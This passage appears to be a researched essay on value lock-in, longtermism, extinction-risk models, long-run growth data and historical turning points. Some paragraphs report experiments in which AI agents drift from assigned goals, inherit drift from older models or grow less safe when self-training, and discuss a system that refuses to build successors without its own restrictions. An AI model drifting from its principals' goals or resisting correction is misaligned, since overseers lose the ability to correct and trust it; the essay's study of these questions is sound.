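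An immortal dictator would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close AI imitation of himself, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The historical evidence on how much dictators' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, presumably because coups, revolts and wars remove most dictators before old age does.

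Rulers could also design their successors, since most future minds will probably be artificial and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictatorship whose citizens were all designed to approve of it would not need to spy on them. Designing successors could freeze values even without a dictator. If moral progress happens partly because each generation questions what its parents believed, a society that designs its children to agree with it could stop making progress without noticing.

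Strong self-modification would let people lock in their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member might do so to prove loyalty. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that wish. This would matter most if the people who changed themselves also held power for a very long time.

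New inventions would stop causing upheavals at technological maturity, when people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Well before then, advanced AI could help rulers foresee droughts, epidemics and their own mistakes. A global concentration of power would remove the pressure of foreign competition. A world dictator might still reflect, or give up power, but would never have to listen to an opposing argument. MacAskill adds that whoever wins a contest for that much power is more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

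The last development is a permanent advantage for defenders. If nobody could profitably attack anyone else, whoever held territory at the start could keep it. MacAskill thinks this could happen when people settle other star systems, which he thinks could happen soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. The rule for dividing up the stars, such as first come, first served or an auction, would then have lasting effects. Nobody knows whether defenders would have this advantage. One commenter on a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance at perhaps 80%.

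Unlike AGI-enforced institutions, this last mechanism doesn't require anyone's values to stay fixed. Even if the owners of a star system changed their values every century, the future would still depend on who the first owners were.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", imagining a world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years, finds a way in that time to hold on for another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent institution. Finnveden and colleagues note that a gradual process would also spread out the cost and let a group stabilise its power first and decide later what to use it for.

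The doubling matters a great deal. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the one before, total more than a million years, and the government has about a 42% chance of surviving them all. If it instead had a 95% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be under 1%. MacAskill's example thus assumes that rulers keep getting better at staying in power, which is the part of his example with the least historical support. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, and the old religion gradually returned after his death.

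MacAskill expects the opportunity to come soon. He cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He also expects an intelligence explosion to give one country or alliance a decisive lead, and the resulting turmoil to give its leaders an excuse for surveillance. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI could change who holds power and how people make decisions well before AGI arrives.

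### MacAskill's estimate and his earlier doubts

MacAskill now expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is his judgement, and he does not derive it.

In 2019, William MacAskill gave this century at most a 1% chance of being the most influential. The biggest change since then has been in his view of AI. That shift had begun by 2022, when his book *What We Owe the Future* suggested that events this century might well determine whether authoritarian or egalitarian values govern the future.

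Parts of the old view are compatible with the new one, because the new figure measures how pivotal the century is, while the old view concerned influence. Two thirds of the variance would remain for later people, who might know much better how to affect it. He can still say that almost nobody alive today will be among the million most influential people ever, since the few who control AI might do most of the settling.

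The expected reductions across all centuries cannot total more than 100%, so if this century's is a third, at most two later centuries could match it. This century would then be among the three most pivotal from now on, out of possibly millions. In 2020 MacAskill treated such a conclusion as a reason to doubt the theories of AI that led to it, but he now accepts such theories as reasonably likely. He must therefore think that the evidence about AI can outweigh the number of future people.

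### Whether effects wash out

Many philosophers doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects on the distant future, because later events will wash those effects out. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that no one can justifiably believe that anything people do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One reason is that he thinks we can't say whether even a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones on that scale. Another is that a long chain of causes has many chances to break. An effect with a 1% chance of disappearing each century has a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a hundred thousand.

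MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

This answers the claim that nothing can last, but not the claim that we cannot predict long-run effects. Roulette is an awkward example because nobody at the table can steer the ball. MacAskill himself says that the reply works only if an effect is predictable as well as lasting. His best cases are those in which somebody deliberately chooses the outcome, such as a constitution that an AGI enforces, since the text is some guide to what the AGI will do.

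The chain of causes is also less fragile if the risk of a break falls over time. If the chance of surviving each of MacAskill's doubling periods is 95%, the chance of surviving 27 of them, which cover more than a billion years, is about 25%. Schwitzgebel doubts that people could bind creative and intelligent descendants to today's values, or that a rigid system would cope with unforeseen problems. A regime would not have to bind citizens who were built to agree with it, so designed successors are an answer to the first doubt, but only if their goals stay the same.

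### Whether stored goals would stay fixed

Keeping a file intact is relatively easy. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, a majority vote among three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong about 0.001% of the time. Adding more copies lowers the error rate exponentially, and keeping them on different continents protects against local disasters.

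Error correction does not prevent changes that come from a system working properly. An AGI that runs a country has to keep learning, and learning could alter its goals if they are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem not to be. Even if a goal stays the same, its meaning can change when the concepts in it shift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several safeguards. An institution could reset its AI systems often, consult fresh copies about important decisions, and let many copies vote. As a last resort, it could keep troubling ideas away from the systems, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

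Recent experiments bear on the idea of resets. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a goal in a simulated stock market and put them under pressure to abandon it. All the agents tended to drift from the goal in long and demanding runs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, telling each to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, the newer models held to their goal almost perfectly. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, two of them, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly adopted its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the tests.

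The experiment gives some support for resets, because models that failed after inheriting a bad history had done well when they started fresh. But a fresh copy of a constitutional AGI would need someone to tell it what had happened since its creation, and that account could reintroduce the drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate. This should catch random errors, but not mistakes that every copy makes.

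Systems that retrain themselves seem even less stable. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model it examined became less safe after training on self-generated data. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that started with well-aligned behaviour but lost it as they learned from rewards during use, and finds that current training methods gave limited protection. None of these systems had the protection that a rich government could afford, such as constant testing against an unmodified original. The results show that goals drift under ordinary precautions, but they don't show what much stronger precautions could achieve.

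AI systems will probably also help design their replacements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a system that refuses to help build any successor without the same restrictions as itself. Developers already struggle to steer one system reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. Developers would also have to give up the ability to correct a system's goals, which many researchers regard as essential for preventing accidents.

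The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argues that firms, cities and nations are more or less immortal, yet their values change greatly, and that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots". He concludes that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and also take over the world, and he doubts that any AI will pull far enough ahead for that. But old programs usually fail because the systems around them change while their code stays the same, so a regime that controlled everything around it could prevent much of this decay.

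Competition is therefore the more serious difficulty. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. A regime can safely stagnate if it has no rivals or if nobody is able to attack it, but one with strong rivals has to keep learning, which exposes it to drift. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts futures that a single AI dominates with futures in which many compete. Deliberate lock-in of values is much more plausible if a single AI dominates.

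Values could also stop changing without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people who learn from an AI system that also learns from them. With one AI and 100 people, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if each side gives the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own evidence. The threshold is this low because, although each person's opinion keeps only a tenth of its weight on the way to the AI and a tenth of that on the way back, the effects of 100 people's opinions add up (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar danger in simulations of personal assistants that follow their users' past preferences. Real societies also have forces that counteract this, and neither model shows that beliefs or values would stay fixed for more than a few generations.

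### What reducing extinction risk is worth

Preventing extinction matters more if humanity would otherwise have a long future. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, at one in six. That total covers some kinds of lock-in as well as extinction, and includes one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten thousand from all natural causes. Earlier, participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees had put the chance of civilisation collapsing by then at 50%.

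It seems obvious that higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Thorstad showed that this is often false. His working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* (2023) is the later version. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

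v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction X, from r to (1 − X)r. Their chance of surviving the century rises by Xr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore Xr × v/r = Xv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. This is because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove now, but also means that those who survive will probably die out soon afterwards.

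Making later centuries more valuable changes this little while risk stays high. Cutting risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.5v if the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number. In the basic model, even making the same cut in every future century would add only about 0.56v.

A short time of perils reverses the result. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level s for good. The safe period is worth S = v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it, and the gain from reducing this century's risk becomes:

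Xv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + Xr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is at most v, but the second can be enormous. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
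| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the perils are temporary, higher risk can make prevention more valuable. If they last two centuries, the second part of the formula is about eight times as large at a risk of 20% per century as at 2%. If they last fifty centuries, it is smaller at 20% than at 2%, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long at the higher risk.

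The case for treating extinction as overwhelmingly important thus depends on safety arriving soon and lasting. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but they did not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. Another reason is political unity, but Thorstad thinks governments would need a far larger increase in their concern for survival than it could provide. Uniting the world would make survival at most twenty times as important to the government of a country with 5% of the world's people. For China or India, each with more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven.

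In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect extinction risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most people who worry about extinction think the source is technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but governments tend to neglect benefits that go mostly to foreigners and future people.

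Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural causes account for less than a thousandth of the total risk. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that travellers could carry. Settlements many light years apart might be safe, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

Thorstad's objections don't show that risk will stay high. The risk can't always have been 20% per century, since the chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries would be less than 1 in 10^190. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high today must therefore think it has risen sharply, and it could fall again. But there is no good reason yet to expect it to fall by a factor of a hundred or more within a few centuries.

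Thorstad mentions in a footnote that a single AI-based authority could end the time of perils, but leaves the idea aside as too complicated for the paper. Finnveden and colleagues describe the same kind of institution, which could stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. To keep the risk at 0.1% per century, such an authority would have to work for about a hundred thousand years on average, well within the period Finnveden and colleagues consider feasible. The strongest argument for preventing extinction now may therefore depend on lock-in being possible. But the same authority could also preserve bad values. If it made every later century worth a tenth as much as the present one, the 16v in the table would fall to about 1.6v.

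## What long-run growth data say about the present

Long-run economic growth can be measured, whereas theories of lock-in can't be tested yet because they describe institutions that nobody has built. For most of history the world economy took many centuries to double. For about the last two centuries it has grown by a few percent a year, which seems normal to people who have never known anything else. Alexander used this record to set a prior. Other writers conclude from it that growth may soon speed up again, or that even its present pace can last for only a small part of a long future.

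### Growth modes and accelerating curves

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a series of exponential growth modes. Within a mode, output always takes the same time to double. These are the figures from his revision of May 2000:

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
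| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the change from farming to industry is very gradual on Hanson's curve. In 2000 output was doubling about every 15 years, and on his curve the industrial mode would not outweigh the farming mode until 2020.

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode arrives and follows this pattern, the economy will double every one to three weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson expected a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expected a mode with a doubling time of a month or less to arrive within a century or so. He called the evidence weak, and three modes provide only two transitions to learn from. The pattern also did not predict when the next mode would begin. If the industrial mode had lasted for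 as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next one would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his equation is:

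growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how much the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after that 9. The whole infinite series takes 63 years, so output on this curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

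Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He does not expect infinite output, but output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, growth depletes natural resources, and output shoots up and then falls to zero.

Economic theory can explain why growth would accelerate. More people have more ideas, and because everyone can use the same idea at once, more ideas make everyone more productive. For most of history, the extra output then fed more people, who had still more ideas. Karnofsky bases his case on this loop, as he summarises in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argues that the loop broke about two hundred years ago, when extra output began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore it, because extra output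 could pay for more AIs to do research. Karnofsky thinks people will more likely than not build such AI this century, and that civilisation could then reach the limits of technology within decades instead of millennia.

### Why growth of 2% cannot last 10,000 years

Even without another acceleration, growth at the present rate has to end fairly soon by the standards of history. After 10,000 years of 2% growth, output would be 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, times today's level. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could reach another galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support more than 10^16 times the output of today's world economy. MacAskill gives 10^19, which implies fewer atoms.

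Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the economy kept growing at its current rate, in 8,200 years there would be several present-day world economies for every atom. Energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years.

The argument goes back to a 2009 post by Hanson, *Limits To Growth*, and Bryan Caplan objected to it immediately. Caplan said that economic growth is growth in value, and that virtual reality could make everyone the emperor of a simulated universe without using more atoms. Hanson had assumed faster growth, with output doubling every 15 years, so in his version each atom would have to support something like one person living 10^140 times above subsistence. He replied that, on a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, someone at subsistence level would turn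 down today's average standard of living for a 1 in 10^69 chance at that life. Hanson doubts that any experience could be that good for creatures like us. Karnofsky reports a similar split among his readers in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Some found 8,200 more years of growth obviously impossible, while others saw no reason why creativity could not go on improving life without more materials.

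If Hanson is right, fast growth is a short phase of history. The economy can grow at 2% a year for at most about 82 more centuries in total, unless it also shrinks a great deal in between, while Earth may stay habitable for ten million centuries. Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. But the calculation does not distinguish this century from the others in that group. MacAskill suggests that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, a 10% chance gives this century 0.1%.

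Future growth may not be spread evenly across the centuries. If growth stays at 2% until it hits the limit, this century will contain about one eighty-second of the economy's remaining doublings. If growth speeds up as Karnofsky expects, this century could contain nearly all of them. Its share would also be large if growth faded. If the growth rate halved every century, for example, this century would contain half of the remaining doublings, although the economy would only ever become about fifty times as large as it is now. Of these three paths, steady growth gives this century the smallest share, even though it sounds like the cautious forecast.

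### Whether fast change makes a period pivotal

MacAskill calls rapid progress the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. The fate of the future may depend on how people handle a few inventions, such as advanced AI or an especially dangerous weapon. The faster people invent things, the more likely they are to reach one of these in any given decade. At 2% growth, output doubles twice in a 70-year life, whereas in Hanson's farming mode a life of that length covered less than a tenth of one doubling.

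MacAskill adds that fast change makes it harder to help people in the distant future. In a stable world, someone can start a project that takes centuries and expect conditions to stay much the same. Few other people want to fund such projects, so some of the best ones should still be available. When technology changes quickly, the success of long plans depends on inventions that nobody can predict. This is a reason to think that people have less influence in periods of fast growth, but it doesn't make those periods less pivotal. It is also a weaker reason if the decisive event is only a few years away, since people can then act without a long plan.

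### Poor data and dates that recede

Curves fitted to 12,000 years of output are based on numbers that are mostly guesses. Brad DeLong, an economic historian who compiled one of the standard series, introduces such figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026). Different sources agree fairly well, but largely because their compilers copy each other. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for MacAskill's book, shows that several well-known series take their early population figures from one atlas published in 1978.

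Errors in long-run population estimates can survive for decades. Hanson's hunting mode relies partly on an estimate by Kenneth Weiss that half a million people were alive at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in Weiss's paper multiply to 9.65 million, and when he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper was wrong. Roodman's own series has only about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, so with the corrected figure, population would have fallen over the intervening hundreds of thousands of years, and Hanson's steady exponential would no longer fit.

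Income is even harder to estimate than population. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by supposing that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. Comparing wealth across such long periods also depends partly on what one values. MacAskill points out that someone who cared above all about eating dodo would consider some people in the past much richer than us.

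Roodman's date changes little if the old figures are all too high or all too low. Raising or lowering them by his estimated margin of error, which is about 100% for 10,000 BC and 25% for 1700, moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. Recent data matter more. When he fits the same curve to figures that stop in 2000, the median date is 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later. With DeLong's figures up to 2000, the date is 2022, which has already passed.

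Earlier curves have been no more accurate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has been slowing for decades. Hanson tested an accelerating curve as an alternative to his growth modes, and it reached infinity in 2004.

The choice of curve often determines the forecast. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of S-shaped curves to the number of notable AI systems built up to 2023. It predicts that growth will be fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough, and it finds no sign of a coming singularity. But an S-shaped curve always levels off, just as Roodman's almost always goes to infinity, and a count of systems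 does not measure what they can do. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant with a growth model of his own remarks that a modeller can make any shape fit, even the Manhattan skyline, by adding an error term.

### Lists of milestones

Lists of great inventions also seem to show history accelerating. Karnofsky cites Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He admits that such books may favour the recent past, but he trusts the general picture, partly because economic growth follows a similar pattern.

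In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber compiles a list of this kind and then explains why readers should distrust it. He counts backwards from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, and farming began 128 lifetimes before, writing 64, and the first industrial revolution 4. In the full list, each interval is half as long as the one before, so the intervals shrink to nothing in 2040. He allows each date an error of about 10% either way. That is generous, because on his logarithmic scale these margins cover about 29% of history. With so many notable events to choose from, it is easy to find one near each date.

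A historian in 1525 could have made a similar list. Printing reached the West around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, to 12 years, then 6, then 3, they would have shrunk to zero around 1540. The historian would probably also have included events that seemed important at the time but that most people have since forgotten.

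Schmidhuber suspects that societies devote about as much memory to the last lifetime as to the two before it, the four before those, and so on. Historians who did this in any century would see important events speeding up towards their own time, even if such events had always happened at the same rate. Schmidhuber, born in 1963, also says he would like to live to see the convergence, a wish that may have influenced his choice of events. Output and population figures are less open to this bias because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which events mattered.

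### Slowing growth

Recent figures are the most reliable, and they do not show growth accelerating. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1. The first eight doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The ninth, which ended in 1995, took 20. Roodman's figures show another doubling between 2000 and 2019, so growth averaged a little under 4% a year. His simplified equation, in which output reaches infinity in 2047, required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Hanson's curve also required faster growth by then. Roodman notes that growth has fallen increasingly far behind his curve since 1960.

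One reason is that population no longer grows with output. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and world population may be shrinking by the end of this century. When Roodman fits his curve to population alone, the median date moves to 2175. New ideas also seem to take more effort to find than they used to. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites slower progress in science and the approaching end of Moore's law, the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on computer chips.

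*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that in many countries and periods, productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. The percentage growth rate therefore falls over time. If output also grew this way, the calculation about atoms would no longer apply. Adding 2% of today's output every year for 10,000 years would make the economy only 201 times as large as it is now.

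All these figures describe economies in which people do the research. They are good evidence about what to expect if that continues, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did the research instead.

### Economic models of AI and growth

Recent models of AI and growth disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project now takes a tenth of the time, and no further improvement in those nine steps will make it faster. Economists call the remaining step, which people still do, a weak link.

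Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the American economy and find that the productivity of machines at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. But as machines take over more tasks, the tasks still done by people hold the economy back more.

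Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites modest forecasts from their paper of a 4% output gain by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In the critique *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner. Even 13% growth would be unprecedented, since output would double in less than six years.

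In other models, growth can explode even when there are bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using machines generates data, and the data allow machines to take over more tasks. Data and capital together make output infinite in finite time, though either alone would produce only finite growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

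The two groups differ in how quickly they assume people will run out of tasks that only people can do. In the ten-step example, if AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, the maximum speed would double every year, from ten times the original to twenty, then forty. If each halving took thirty years instead, the maximum would rise by about 2.3% a year, roughly the growth that rich countries are used to. A single task that nobody could ever automate would stop the process. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even unlimited computing power would leave some work for people if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price.

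AI research might escape these limits sooner than the rest of the economy, because much of it happens on computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when total past research effort doubles. If the answer is less than one, research labour grows proportionally less than past effort, and growth slows. If it is more than one, and nothing else holds research back, growth accelerates. If research labour is proportional to past effort raised to the power r, and this labour adds to the total effort, then effort grows according to Roodman's equation with B = r − 1.

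AI systems must become both more capable and cheaper to run. If running costs don't fall, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. Cheaper AI therefore adds researchers, as population growth used to do in Karnofsky's loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inputs that could still run short, including human labour, data, and computing power for experiments and training. These models do not show whether AI research is speeding up now.

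Even if explosive growth is coming, it may be slow to appear in the statistics. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), earlier research found that companies often spend heavily on reorganising themselves around a new technology before any gains appear in the figures.

A period could also be pivotal without explosive growth. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

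## How historians recognise turning points

Growth figures can show that a period was unusual, but not whether it could have gone differently. Historians and political scientists try to work that out for particular events, such as the outbreak of a war or the founding of a court. Their methods work best on short events with few decision-makers and good archives. They fit AI development less well because it has already lasted years, involves thousands of people and has no known ending.

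### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a short period in which choices have an unusually high chance of setting institutions on a lasting course. Political scientists have applied the term, often loosely, to everything from the birth of party systems to the end of the Cold War. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that this research has no theory of causality, so it is hard to tell what a scholar means by calling an event a critical juncture.

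Capoccia and Kelemen give a stricter account of turning points in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). The usual limits on powerful people must loosen for a while, which gives them more options and makes their choices matter more. Those choices must then start a process that makes it harder and harder to go back.

This excludes some events that most people would call turning points. A slow cause can make an outcome steadily more likely until it happens, so that there is no short period in which anyone's choice is especially likely to change it. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point. Karnofsky's loop between output and ideas is one such slow cause. If it leads to AGI, the arrival of AGI will be more like a tipping point, although decisions about who controls the technology could still form a critical juncture.

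Under this definition, a crisis can be a critical juncture even if it changes nothing. A democracy that nearly collapses and then recovers counts if collapse was a real possibility. Scholars who study only collapses can misjudge which decisions mattered, because they have no surviving democracies for comparison. Capoccia's own work on Europe between the world wars therefore covers democracies that survived as well as those that fell.

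Capoccia and Kelemen judge how critical a juncture was by two measures. The probability jump is how far the juncture raised the chance of the outcome, and it counts for more if the outcome ended up nearly certain. Temporal leverage is how long the legacy lasted relative to the juncture itself. They suggest combining the two like this:

criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

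A good example of a turning point is January 1933, which ended with Hitler's appointment as German chancellor. The historian Henry Ashby Turner identified about a dozen men whose decisions mattered that month, and concluded from the documents that they were free to choose. Full democracy was no longer possible, but a military regime still was, because the army could keep order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazis were losing votes.

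Capoccia and Kelemen give no probabilities. If the chance of a consolidated Nazi regime rose from 20% to 90% during the month, the first part of the formula is 0.7 ÷ 1.105, or 0.63. The regime lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as the juncture. Multiplying 0.63 by ln(144), which is about 5, gives a score of about 3.1.

The example also shows an ambiguity in T₂. The formula defines it as the time until the outcome, but for January 1933 Capoccia and Kelemen use the time that the regime lasted. If the outcome is a consolidated dictatorship, which Hitler had by August 1934, T₂ is about eighteen months and the score drops to 1.8. They offer the formula as a way to see what rival accounts disagree about, and do not expect historians to calculate scores. The formula explains why a decision that raises an outcome's chance from 10% to 60% years ahead can matter more than one that raises it from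 90% to 95% a few hours ahead.

Critical junctures can be very hard to notice. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, included a clause that let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The clause brought the court a steady flow of cases, which it used to build something close to a federal constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen rate the court's landmark rulings of 1963 and 1964 lower than the clause, although the rulings, which gave people rights under European law and placed that law above national law, look more like a turning point. The doctrines took until 1979 to become established across the Community, and the court had the motive and the cases to make the same rulings later if it had not made them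 then.

The formula is poorly suited to studying the very long run. Its logarithm keeps events in the distant past from automatically scoring highest. But it also means that, with the same probability jump, a ten-year juncture that locked in a government for a million years would score only about 2.3 times as high as January 1933. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone made a choice, since an asteroid strike could produce a large jump too. Evidence of choice has to come from records like Turner's, and many of the equivalent records about AI are still inside companies.

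The longer a juncture lasts, the more likely the usual constraints on leaders are to return. A decade or more of AI development is therefore probably better treated as several possible junctures, each for a particular institution, than as one long one.

### Changing one thing and tracing the effects

To claim that a decision mattered is to claim that events would have gone differently without it. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that historians cannot do without such claims, because they are part of what "making a difference" means. Herodotus made one when he wrote that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not won at Salamis. Many historians still distrust these claims, which E. H. Carr called parlour games, because a historian can choose any starting point, make up what happened next, and reach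 the conclusion he wanted.

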